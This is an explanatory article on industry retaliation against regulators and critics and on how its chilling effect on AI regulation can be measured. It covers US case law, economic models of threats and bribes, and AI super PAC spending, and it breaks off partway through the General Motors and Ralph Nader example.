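# Industry retaliation against regulators and critics, and its chilling effect on AI oversight

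## What retaliation and chilling effect mean, and how they can be measured

Industry retaliation occurs when companies, or groups they fund, punish people for making, enforcing or informing the rules for an industry. Critics have accused tobacco, soft-drink, drug, firearms and cryptocurrency companies of it, and more recently AI developers and their investors. Critics usually also claim that the attacks frighten people who were not targeted, so that legislators write fewer bills, agencies bring fewer cases and scientists drop sensitive topics. Lawyers and social scientists call this a chilling effect. The companies usually answer that they are defending their interests by the same means as everyone else in politics. Both claims can be true, but neither is a measure of how much oversight the attacks have deterred.

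Much of the dispute in AI has concerned three state measures. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harms. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act requires such developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, and an AI-industry super PAC spent heavily to oppose him. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

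### Definitions

Oversight means making, enforcing or informing the rules for an industry. Examples include a legislator drafting a bill, an agency issuing a fine, a scientist measuring a harm, an employee reporting one and an advocacy group campaigning about one. Retaliation is a burden or loss that someone imposes on a person or organization because of that work. Arguing against the work, however fiercely, is not retaliation. Retaliation can be lawful, and it is not necessarily wrong.

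US law defines retaliation more narrowly, and the definition applies to governments. A person who sues a public body for retaliation must show that it took an adverse action it would not have taken without a retaliatory motive, as the Supreme Court explained in *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022). The action must also be serious enough to deter speech. A college board's verbal censure of one of its own trustees did not qualify, partly because elected representatives are expected to tolerate some criticism and keep speaking. The rule does not bind companies, but its requirements of causation and seriousness are also useful for judging their conduct.

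A chilling effect occurs when people abandon, soften or never begin oversight because they fear retaliation. The idea comes from free-speech law. *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) traces it to a 1952 opinion by Justice Felix Frankfurter about a loyalty oath for public employees in Oklahoma. Legal writers still tend to define it as a result of state action. For Youn (2013), it occurs when a government's action indirectly deters a speaker from exercising free-speech rights. *The Concept of Chilling Effect* (Open Society Foundations, 2021) also starts with state action, but its definition includes people who hold back from their professional duties for fear of threats or smear campaigns. Pressure from a company may cause the same fear, but the people affected usually cannot bring a constitutional claim against the company.

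An attack on one person can deter many others because, as Canes-Wrone and Dorf explain, information is a public good. A speaker captures little of its value but bears all the legal risk of speaking, so a modest threat can outweigh the small reward. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a legislator with a safety bill or a researcher with an unwelcome finding.

Regulatory chill is a chilling effect in which a government delays or weakens a rule because it fears litigation by the firms affected. Berge and Berger (2019) suggest that some of this chill may be sound risk management. Their working paper, *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, examines the treaty tribunals where foreign investors can sue governments. The opposite of a chilling effect is backfire, in which an attack leaves its target or the target's cause stronger than before.

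### The forms that attacks take

Most of the attacks fall into six groups. The first four follow the categories in *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024), a University of Bath review of published cases.

- Public discrediting: attacks on a critic's competence, honesty or motives, in the press, online or through a front group.
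- Legal threats and suits. These include the SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, a weak claim that burdens a critic with cost and delay. They also include the third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit.
- Complaints and records requests: accusations to an employer, a funder or an authority, and freedom-of-information demands that consume weeks of staff time.
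- Surveillance, from infiltrating meetings to compiling files on individuals.
- Attacks on jobs or budgets. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications on eight industries and found attempts to block funding for unwelcome research and to remove scientists from positions of power.
- Election spending against a legislator, or the credible threat of it.

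Forms of retaliation differ in who can use them and against whom. Anyone can file a complaint, but only a rich opponent can finance a credible campaign against a sitting legislator. Targets also have different things to lose, such as a legislator's seat or a professor's research grant.

### Telling retaliation from opposition

A lawsuit, a records request or an attack advertisement can be retaliation or ordinary opposition, so the form alone settles little. Five questions help.

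Whether an act is retaliation depends partly on whether it targets a person or body rather than a proposal. Advertisements claiming that a bill will destroy jobs attack a proposal, while advertisements about the sponsor's character, or a call to cut the budget of the agency that would enforce the bill, target a person or body. It also matters whether the act responds to past oversight. Lobbying before a vote aims to change that vote. Spending against a legislator whose law has already passed cannot do so, though it may punish the legislator, warn others, or simply help elect someone with different views.

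One test for retaliation is whether the burden it imposes is out of proportion to its stated purpose. A company that sues a competitor may need a charity's emails about one meeting, but it is less likely to need every message the charity has exchanged with legislators and donors. European lawmakers have written this idea into law. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) defines an abusive suit as one that pursues unfounded claims and whose main purpose is to prevent, restrict or penalise public participation. Signs of that purpose include excessive claims, multiple suits over similar matters, intimidation and bad-faith delay. According to the directive's preamble, a well-founded claim is not abusive, but a claim with a little merit can be if the claimant demands a manifestly excessive sum.

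The last two questions are whether the sponsor is hidden and whether the claims are false. A company that attacks in its own name accepts some risk to its reputation and lets the audience discount its claims. Legg and colleagues found that concealed sponsorship is a recurring strategy. But concealment alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because front groups also argue about proposals as well as attacking critics. False claims are stronger evidence. Exposing a scientist's undisclosed funding may be legitimate scrutiny if the charge is accurate, even if it wrecks the scientist's career.

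The questions are not equally important. An act is retaliation only if it harms a person or body and is connected to their oversight work. Disproportion, concealment and falsehood are evidence about motive, and they make an act harder to defend. Election spending often meets the definition while being lawful, open and accurate, so people who agree on all the facts of a campaign can still disagree about whether it was an abuse.

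Tests of this kind have critics. In 2016 the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop proposed a set of "red flags" for telling scientific scrutiny from harassment. Lewandowsky defended them in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, arguing that if scientists must disclose their data and conflicts of interest, so must those who attack them. Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich replied in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science* (2016) that general rules for sorting good criticism from bad could do more harm than good. They argued that the red flags grouped patient groups and other lay critics with tobacco companies, without evidence that they behaved alike. This is a fair warning against scoring an act mechanically, but a weaker objection to asking the same questions of everybody, including wealthy donors who favour regulation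 and spend against its opponents.

### Why chilling is hard to measure

Chilling effects are hard to measure because there is no record when a bill is never written, a researcher decides against a study, or a drafter leaves out a clause after a call from counsel. The people who know often have reason to keep quiet. For IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, Van Harten and Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials and mainly in Ontario, Canada. They note that government decision-making is typically not public, and that a government has its reputation to protect if it changed a rule to appease an investor.

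Counting attacks is not enough to measure a chilling effect, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. If an industry has a large election fund and no visible opponents, it may have deterred them all, or it may never have had any. The industry's critics risk making their claim unfalsifiable if they treat many attacks as proof of intimidation and few attacks as proof that intimidation worked.

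Motive is also hard to determine, because a legislator may drop a bill out of fear, after being persuaded, or for lack of time. US courts have struggled with the same problem. According to *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Supreme Court has never set out a test for when a claim of chilled speech is sufficient. The Court turned away people who said army surveillance had inhibited them, because a "subjective chill" was not enough. But it heard the claim of an exhibitor of foreign films who could show that an official "political propaganda" label threatened his reputation and his chances of re-election.

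### An invented example

Suppose that 30 of the 100 members of a legislature would sponsor an AI safety bill. (In practice, we could observe only who signs, not who would be willing to.) An industry group then runs a costly campaign against one of the 30, and in the next session a similar bill attracts 24 sponsors. Did the campaign deter six people?

The fall in willing sponsors does not by itself show that the attack caused it. The economy may have worsened, the governor may have come out against the bill, or a federal proposal may have made it look redundant. We need to compare these legislators with similar ones who faced the same bill and the same events without the attack, perhaps in a neighbouring state. Suppose this second chamber also has 100 members and began with 30 willing sponsors. The effect of the attack is the change in the first chamber minus the change in the second.

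| Sponsors in the comparison chamber, next session | Change there | Sponsors lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | −6 | 0 |
| 27 | −3 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 6 |
| 33 | +3 | 9 |

The last row is easy to overlook. If support was growing elsewhere, an attack can deter more people than the visible fall in support suggests, and it could deter people even if support did not visibly fall.

The subtraction is only as reliable as the match between the two chambers. If the industry attacked in the first state because support there was already falling, the estimated effect will include a decline that would have happened anyway. If news of the attack also frightened legislators in the second state, the estimate will be too low. The fall could also be due to chance. If each legislator independently had a 30 per cent chance of sponsoring in each session, the difference in the number of sponsors between two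 sessions would have a standard deviation of about 6.5, so a fall of six would be unremarkable. Actual sponsorship is steadier than that, but one attack in one chamber is still weak evidence.

Sponsors can also be lost for reasons other than fear. If the attacked legislator lost the election, one of the six was removed by voters rather than deterred. The net loss of six may also combine nine sponsors who withdrew with three who signed in defiance, and it doesn't show whether the remaining 24 put forward a weaker bill.

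### Four kinds of evidence

The best evidence of how much oversight the attacks deterred is a count of oversight actions before and after the attacks, with a comparison group. The next best is a comparison of lawmakers' votes with their exposure to money, followed by surveys of targets, and then internal documents in which a company states its intent.

A good measure of a chilling effect tests a prediction that could prove false. Canes-Wrone and Dorf studied US state laws against late-term abortion because they knew of no adequate data on speech. If the laws had no chilling effect, the rate of abortions just before the legal limit should have stayed the same or risen, as some women had abortions earlier. They found that the rate fell, even after they controlled for public opinion and the number of providers. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the June 2013 revelations about US government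 surveillance as a cutoff and found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics dropped afterwards.

Counting many cases can also show that a striking example is not typical. New Zealand delayed its plain-packaging law for tobacco until 2016, after Australia had defeated a claim by Philip Morris against similar rules. Berge and Berger warn that such cases may be outliers that researchers chose for their outcome. They compared 855 investor claims, brought against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017, with those countries' environmental regulation and found no overall chill. Pending claims were associated with less new regulation in states with high regulatory capacity, but with more in states with low capacity.

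Votes and political spending are both on the public record in the United States, so researchers can test whether legislators who face more industry spending vote differently. But a correlation would not by itself show that legislators voted out of fear, because industries support politicians who already agree with them and attack those who look beatable. Roll-call votes also leave out bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

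Surveys can detect chilling effects that leave no public record. In 2003, politicians and a religious lobby singled out a set of US government health grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) wrote to all 162 researchers who held those grants, none of whom had lost funding. Of the 82 who replied, about half now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had reframed or dropped studies. Roughly a tenth said the experience had strengthened their commitment. But about half of those contacted did not reply, people who have left a field are especially hard to find, and a survey of targets cannot show how researchers who were not targeted responded.

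Internal company documents are the strongest evidence that an act was retaliation, because they establish motive more firmly than any survey could. For example, Evans-Reeves and colleagues describe Philip Morris files, made public through litigation in the late 1990s, that contain plans to reduce tobacco-control groups' funding and weaken their credibility. Such documents do not establish that the plans worked, and they tend to surface only after a court has forced a company to open its files, often decades after the events.

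## The case that attacks deter oversight

Many critics of industry believe that companies attack one opponent mainly to frighten the others. Public-health researchers have long held this view of tobacco, alcohol and food companies. Encode, a small AI policy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and similar groups see legal demands the same way. Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy group, applies the idea to election spending. Its report *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency companies in 2024 pioneered using their wealth "to discipline sitting lawmakers and candidates" (quoted in Pearls and Irritations, 2026).

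An unnamed political operative told *The New Yorker* that attack ads by the crypto super PAC Fairshake served as a warning to any politician "even slightly critical of us", according to the extract in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024). An anonymous remark is weak evidence of Fairshake's intent, but economists have worked out in some detail how such a warning could succeed and under what conditions.

### The iceberg model

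US industries give politicians surprisingly little money compared with what they gain from government policy. In 1998, by a government estimate, the federal sugar programme brought American producers a net gain of more than $1 billion. The industry made $2.8 million in political contributions over that two-year election cycle. Some researchers concluded that contributions must have little effect on policy, but Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, suggested that contributions are small because politicians are also responding to the threat that the money will go to their opponents if they refuse to help.

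Their model has two candidates, A and B, and one interest group. The group wants a policy, such as a tariff, that every voter dislikes to some degree. It doesn't care who wins as long as the winner supports the policy, while the candidates care only about winning. The group first announces what it will pay and on what conditions. The candidates then decide how far to support the policy, and the group pays accordingly.

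The median voter decides the election, and votes for A if

b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0.

Here b is the voters' average leaning towards A, and ε is a random shift in opinion. A candidate's support for the group's policy is τ, and W(τ) is the median voter's view of that support. W is zero for a candidate who offers no support and falls as support grows. The last two terms are the group's gifts to each campaign. A candidate therefore loses votes by helping the group and gains votes by having more money than the opponent.

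In most earlier models, a candidate's payment depended only on that candidate's own position. Chamon and Kaplan let it depend on the opponent's position too, so the group can promise to pay B only if A refuses to help. If A refuses, A receives nothing and B receives M, the most the group can give to one candidate. A will therefore accept any deal that leaves A at least as likely to win as refusing would.

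The condition becomes simple if we measure support by the campaign money a candidate would need to win back the votes it costs, so that W(τ) = −τ. A then accepts as long as

τA ≤ M + mA − mB,

and B accepts as long as τB ≤ M + mB − mA.

In Chamon and Kaplan's example, the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate, A, and threatens to give $10,000 to B if A refuses. A's support is then worth $2,000 + $10,000 = $12,000. B receives nothing but provides support worth $8,000, because B's refusal would raise the group's gift to A from $2,000 to $10,000. Without threats, the group would have had to pay A $12,000 and B $8,000 for the same support, which is $18,000 more than it paid.

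The same formulas show what happens with larger and smaller gifts when M is $10,000:

| Gift to A | A's support | B's support |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The total is $20,000 in every row. A gift moves support from B to A, which is worth paying for only if A is much more likely to win. In a close race, the group does best to give nothing and rely on the threat to influence both candidates.

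Threats are also cheap because a group can use the same money to threaten many politicians at once. Eleven of the sugar industry's political action committees (PACs) each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most they could legally give to one candidate. Together they could have threatened each of the 435 winners of House races with $110,000 for an opponent. Chamon and Kaplan put the sum of those threats at $48 million, or 40 times what the committees actually gave in House races. But the industry's committees had only about $800,000 in reserve, enough to carry out the threat in at most seven races, even if 50 members had defied the industry together. Their model covers a single race, so it doesn't account for this weakness.

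Limits on contributions weaken threats because they reduce M. If the limit in the table fell from $10,000 to $5,000, the total support the group could obtain would fall from $20,000 to $10,000. Visible giving might still rise, since a group with weaker threats has more reason to pay. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and a related ruling removed the limits on spending independent of candidates, which made super PACs possible. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that this would increase interest groups' influence, although the largest groups might spend less because threats alone would be enough. If so, we cannot judge an industry's influence by whether its election spending goes up or down.

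Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on contributions in US House races from 1984 to 1990. They treated a PAC as a special interest if it gave each main party between 25 and 75 per cent of its money, and as partisan otherwise. Special interests almost never backed both candidates in a race, although standard models predict that they will split their money evenly in very close ones. Even when the winner took 51 per cent of the vote or less, offsetting gifts made up only 7.4 per cent of their contributions. Special interests also gave more to safe winners, who received about $182,000 on average in 2010 dollars, than to candidates in close races, who received $133,000. Partisan groups gave more to candidates in close races than to safe winners.

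These results fit the theory, but nobody observed a threat. A company that wants access to whoever holds office would also give to safe winners and avoid funding their opponents. The average safe winner received more than the average candidate in a close race, but special interests gave more in total to each close race than to each safe one, about $266,000 against $185,000. The simplest form of the model predicts that they would give nothing to close races. Chamon and Kaplan can account for these gifts by assuming that the groups care far more about the policy than voters do, at least at first, but that assumption makes the prediction harder to test.

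Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document, and offer the tobacco industry as an example of retaliation. In 1990 the industry's PACs divided their money almost equally between the parties. After Democrats backed laws and lawsuits against the industry, their share fell to 33 per cent in the 1994 cycle and 21 per cent in 1998. Chamon and Kaplan argue that the companies were not simply trying to elect friendlier politicians, because Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco still gave mostly to candidates who were going to win easily, where donations were unlikely to change the result.

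Even more complete counts of political spending miss some of the influence companies have. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, added up several kinds of political spending by S&P 500 companies, including lobbying and politically motivated charity, and found an average of about $7 million per company for 2015–16. They warn that this figure leaves out threats that companies never had to carry out, such as a threat to fund a primary challenger.

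### Honest officials under pressure

The iceberg model is about elections, but appointed officials can also be afraid of an industry. In *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), politicians want to be re-elected, so they would always choose good policies if nobody harassed them. Once an interest group can harass them, they choose good policies only in some circumstances, and needed reforms may come late. The model assumes that all politicians are honest, that the group offers no bribes and that everyone believes its threats, so bad policy does not require corrupt politicians. Di Tella told ProMarket that the idea came partly from knowing people in government who took no money but still could not deliver good regulation because they feared the consequences for themselves and their families.

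*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that uses both bribes and threats to influence officials. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges, but the model also covers smear campaigns and legal harassment. An official who does the group a favour receives a bribe, b, and bears a cost, c, from a guilty conscience or the risk of being caught. An official who refuses suffers a punishment, p. The official gives in if b − c ≥ −p, which means that the bribe and the punishment together are at least as large as the cost. If c is $100,000, a group that can inflict $60,000 of damage needs to offer a bribe of only $40,000.

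In this model the official ends up worse off by p either way. An official who refuses takes the punishment, and one who gives in receives a bribe that is p less than the cost of giving in. This makes public office less attractive, so the most able people take private jobs. If this is right, attacks deter some oversight by keeping able people from running for office or joining an agency. Like the 2003 model, this one assumes that the threats are credible. It also assumes that the group makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and an official who could bargain would do better.

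Regulators may also hold back without any bribe or unfair attack. Leaver (2009), *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models regulators who want to make good decisions but also to look competent. For example, an electricity company's costs may have fallen. If they have, the regulator should cut the company's prices, and if not, it should leave them alone. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only imperfect information about them. The company lets it be known that it will publicise any mistaken price cut but keep quiet about a mistake in its favour.

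This selective criticism most affects less able regulators. Suppose good regulators read the evidence correctly 90 per cent of the time and weaker ones 60 per cent, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Outsiders will expect about 75 per cent of tough decisions to be right. A weaker regulator knows their own chance is only 60 per cent, and can avoid being found out by being generous. Weaker regulators will still be tough sometimes, because if only good regulators were tough, a tough decision would be a sign of ability. But if they care enough about their reputation, they will be generous too often.

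Leaver assumes that regulators know their own ability, that companies know the facts better than anyone else and that publicity costs the company nothing. She suggests that the effect would weaken if more groups were well informed, since a consumer group could publicise mistakes the company keeps quiet about. In this model, oversight can suffer even when companies don't retaliate and every complaint is true.

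Leaver compared US state commissions that set electricity prices. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their reputation with future employers, and so be more willing to review a company's prices when its costs are falling. If companies were bribing commissioners, longer terms should have the opposite effect, because the two sides would have more time to build trust. Leaver found that longer terms went with more reviews and lower household bills. An earlier version of the paper (Leaver 2007) estimated that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about six percentage points on average, and that an extra year in the term saved a household roughly $20 a year. This is better evidence than the House contributions because the two theories predict opposite effects, but it is still indirect, since Leaver inferred the regulators'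 fear of criticism from the length of their terms.

### Making an example of someone

None of these models explains why anyone should believe a threat. Punishing a legislator who has already voted costs money and does not change the vote, so a group that cared only about that legislator would not do it. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) showed that punishment may be worthwhile if other officials are watching.

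In the model, a group deals with officials one after another. Each official sees how the group treated the earlier ones but doesn't know whether the group is "tough" and always punishes a refusal, or "weak" and would rather save its money. A weak group that lets a refusal pass reveals its weakness and must pay every later official the full price, so it can gain by punishing a refusal at a loss. The group also punishes officials who would refuse whatever it did, although this cannot change their minds.

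In the paper's numerical example, ten officials each want 3 units to do the group a favour, and the group can inflict a loss of 1.3 units by giving up 1 unit itself. The group is sure to punish a refusal by any of the first six officials, so each settles for 1.7 units. The price then rises because the group has less reason to punish when fewer officials are left to impress. Even with only two officials, the group gets some benefit from a reputation if they think it might be tough. An industry that expects many years of legislation has more reason to make an early example of someone than one facing a single bill.

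The imaginary 100-member legislature with 30 willing sponsors of an AI safety bill can also show how one attack affects many people. Suppose that the industry can afford hostile campaigns against three of the 30, and that each campaign does its target 100 points of harm, counting lost votes, time and reputation. At first, the legislators think there is a 10 per cent chance that the industry would run the campaigns. Each sponsor's risk of being targeted is then 0.10 × 3/30, or 1 per cent, and the expected harm from sponsoring the bill is 1 point.

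The industry now attacks one sponsor, and the others raise their estimate from 10 to 60 per cent. Each sponsor's risk rises to 6 per cent and the expected loss to 6 points. Any legislator who expected to gain between 1 and 6 points from sponsoring the next bill will now decline to do so. The victim has lost 100 points, but the other 29 together face an extra 29 × 5 = 145 points of expected loss, so on these numbers the onlookers bear more of the burden than the victim.

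When some sponsors leave, those who stay are in more danger, because the industry can still afford three campaigns:

| Number of sponsors | Each sponsor's risk before the attack | Each sponsor's risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 6% |
| 15 | 2% | 12% |
| 6 | 5% | 30% |

One attack could therefore start a series of withdrawals. Legislators who act together are much safer. If all 100 members of the chamber signed the bill, each would face a risk of less than 2 per cent even after the attack.

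*Plata o Plomo?* describes how the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and murder. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Attack advertisements are unlikely to have anything like this effect, but the case shows that punishing a few people can lead many others to resign.

### Why AI overseers might be easy to deter

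These methods look likely to work well in AI. Few legislators specialise in it, so the industry can concentrate its money on a handful of sponsors, as in the last row of the table. Most other legislators have little to gain from an AI bill, so a small increase in risk may keep them away. Advocacy groups are often tiny, so a single legal demand can be a heavy burden. People who understand AI well enough to regulate it can usually earn far more in the industry, so *Plata o Plomo?* suggests that some of them would never enter public service.

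The companies also have enough money to fund groups that can threaten many legislators at once and carry out the threat against several. The Nation reported in May 2026 that 14 super PACs funded by AI and crypto companies had raised more than $321 million for that year's elections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) traced $50 million from technology and AI companies to one super PAC, Leading the Future.

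However, the iceberg model has only one interest group, and the AI industry is divided. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that says it supports tighter regulation. In the model's terms, a donor who reliably matched every dollar of hostile spending would cancel the threat. Such donors could also threaten legislators who oppose regulation.

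The case that attacks deter oversight depends on several premises, and the evidence from real industries has to test each of them:

- Other overseers notice the attack and connect it with the victim's oversight work. If they think the victim lost because of a scandal or a weak campaign, they have no reason to change their own behaviour.
- They expect the industry to do the same to them. This depends on how much money it has left and on how many people it would have to punish.
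- The attack really hurts its target. In the iceberg model, money always moves votes in the direction the donor wants. A legislator who wins anyway, or becomes famous for having been attacked, makes oversight look less costly.
- Enough overseers are close to indifferent. Those who care strongly about a bill or a research question will carry on despite a moderate increase in risk.
- No one makes up the loss. Rival donors, free lawyers, secure jobs or a supportive public could all reduce the cost of being attacked.
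- The oversight was worth having. Chamon and Kaplan assume that every voter dislikes what the industry wants, but some AI bills may be badly designed, and the public might be better off without them.

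## The case that attacks are ordinary politics, or that they fail

Some defenders of industry argue that what critics call retaliation is lawful political participation, and that advocates of regulation do the same. Others argue that attacks on overseers rarely achieve much and sometimes leave an industry worse off. Either argument could be right without the other, since whether an attack is lawful doesn't determine whether it works.

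### The right to petition

Around 1950, a group of railroads in the eastern United States was losing freight to trucks and hired a public relations firm to turn voters and legislators against the trucking companies. The firm wrote material that appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The truckers blamed the campaign for the Pennsylvania governor's veto of a bill to allow heavier loads, and they sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The trial judge found that the railroads had meant to hurt the truckers "in every way possible even though they secured no legislation".

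The railroads nevertheless won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Justice Hugo Black accepted the finding about their motive but held that it made no difference. He reasoned that officials in a democracy need to hear what people want, and that people who stand to gain from a law supply much of the information governments act on. Almost any publicity campaign about a law will injure somebody, he wrote, and its sponsors may welcome the harm, but a rule against causing it would outlaw all such campaigns. Black thought the fake citizens' groups were unethical but concluded that the Sherman Act regulated business rather than political activity.

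The Court followed the same reasoning in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), so lawyers call the rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The doctrine is awkward for critics of industry because it protects attempts to influence officials whatever the motive, and an accusation of retaliation usually depends on motive.

The doctrine does not protect a "mere sham", in which a company pretends to seek government action but is really trying to harm a competitor directly. In the later case *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited*, some California trucking companies had allegedly jointly funded opposition to nearly every application their rivals made for operating rights, whatever its merits, and had made sure the rivals knew. Justice William O. Douglas (1972) held that the right of petition covers courts and agencies too, but that companies can lose its protection if they use a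 pattern of baseless claims to keep others from using those courts and agencies. Companies therefore have more freedom to campaign for laws that hurt their opponents than to use legal procedure to stop those opponents from being heard. Both cases were antitrust disputes between businesses, however, and neither decided how far such conduct discourages oversight.

### Spending against incumbents

Super PACs exist partly because SpeechNow, a small association, wanted to run advertisements in 2008 attacking two incumbents who it believed did not sufficiently support free speech. The advertisements would have cost about $12,000 to make and $400,000 to broadcast. One supporter was ready to give $110,000, but federal law limited each person's gifts to such a group to $5,000 a year.

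While SpeechNow was challenging the limit on contributions to it, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* struck down a ban on election spending by companies and unions. The Court held that independent spending does not corrupt candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, Chief Judge David Sentelle (2010) concluded that contributions to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt anyone either, so the government may not cap them, even to give opposing views equal resources. It may still require the group to disclose its donors.

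On this view, a legislator who drops a bill for fear of advertisements is afraid of the voters who will see them, which is how elections are supposed to work. Environmental groups may try to unseat a legislator who votes for oil drilling, and AI companies may do the same to the author of an AI law. The argument is most convincing when the advertisements are about the law that provoked them, since voters learn nothing about that law from advertisements on other subjects.

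### Gathering evidence and challenging weak claims

Companies in a lawsuit also have a broad right to seek evidence, even from people outside the case. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and whoever serves a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden on the recipient. OpenAI defended its 2025 subpoenas to Encode and other groups as a search for evidence in its litigation with Elon Musk. A company that suspects a rival of secretly paying its critics may have no other way to find out.

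Overseers also make mistakes, and the companies they criticise are often best placed to find them. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer who campaigned for safer cars, opened his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* by claiming that the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM), was prone to skid out of control and roll over. Federal engineers later tested the car and concluded that it handled at least as well as some other cars of its day, as the journalist Kenneth Whyte recounts in Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021). By then GM had stopped making it. Harder questioning of Nader's evidence in 1965 might have helped the public as well as GM.

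### Both sides fight hard

The truckers who sued the railroads also had front groups. They arranged for people in other industries to lobby legislators without revealing who had asked them to. The trial judge excused this as self-defence, but the U.S. Supreme Court described the dispute as a "no-holds-barred fight" between two industries competing for the same business.

Advocates of regulation can be just as harsh as industry. According to Quillette, trial lawyers promoted car safety in the 1960s under the slogan "Stop Murder by Motor", with President Lyndon Johnson's endorsement. Public Citizen calls the political groups it opposes "corporate supremacist". In AI, groups that favour safety rules spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores in the 2026 congressional primary, while Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*,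 2026).

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". One side signals that it will target legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input, and the other that it will support those who lead the push for regulation. As an industry representative, Kovacevich concedes part of the critics' case, that one attack is meant to influence many people. But both sides use this method, so anyone who objects only to the industry's signal needs another reason. Financial interest alone is not enough, because Anthropic, which funds the other side, also has a business that AI laws will affect.

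### Whether money changes votes

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies spend so little on politics. The iceberg model is one answer. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) gives a simpler one, that companies give little because they get little in return. In 2000, defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. The average PAC gift to a candidate was $1,700, and only 4 per cent of gifts came close to the $10,000 limit. Two-fifths of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC.

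Ansolabehere and colleagues objected to earlier models in which, as in the iceberg model, a single donor gets a large return on a small contribution. If political money earned such returns, they argued, other companies would rush to invest. They also doubted that politicians depend on any one industry. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, in gifts that averaged $115. Such donors cannot expect a favour in return, and probably give for much the same reasons that they give to charity.

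They then looked at nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money affects how members of Congress vote. In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction. Many of the articles could not rule out that groups simply give to legislators who already agree with them, so the three researchers ran their own test. They took the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. Their results imply the following effects for an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs, which was roughly one standard deviation:

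| What the comparison holds constant | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Party, region and how the district votes | +1.9 points |
| Party and the district itself | +0.4 points |
| The individual legislator | +0.1 points |

Only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it is tiny compared with the difference of more than 30 points between Republicans and Democrats. The last row compares the same legislators across years, and their votes hardly changed when they received more corporate money.

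This is good evidence that gifts do not buy many votes, but weaker evidence about threats. If a legislator feared an industry equally in every year, the comparison in the last row would not detect the effect of that fear. The data also come from a time when PACs mostly gave money to candidates. PACs spent only about $20 million independently on the 2000 elections, a small fraction of what super PACs funded by AI and crypto companies raised for the 2026 elections.

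### General Motors and Ralph Nader

The classic example of an attack that backfired began with a Senate inquiry. In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on what the federal government should do about traffic deaths, which carmakers had long blamed on drivers and roads. Nader advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay while finishing *Unsafe at Any Speed*. That July, Senator Robert Kennedy embarrassed GM's leaders by getting them to admit that the company had made $1.7 billion in a year and spent about $1.25 million on safety research. The $1.25 million covered only outside research, and GM later put its total safety spending at $193 million a year, but this didn't undo the embarrassment.

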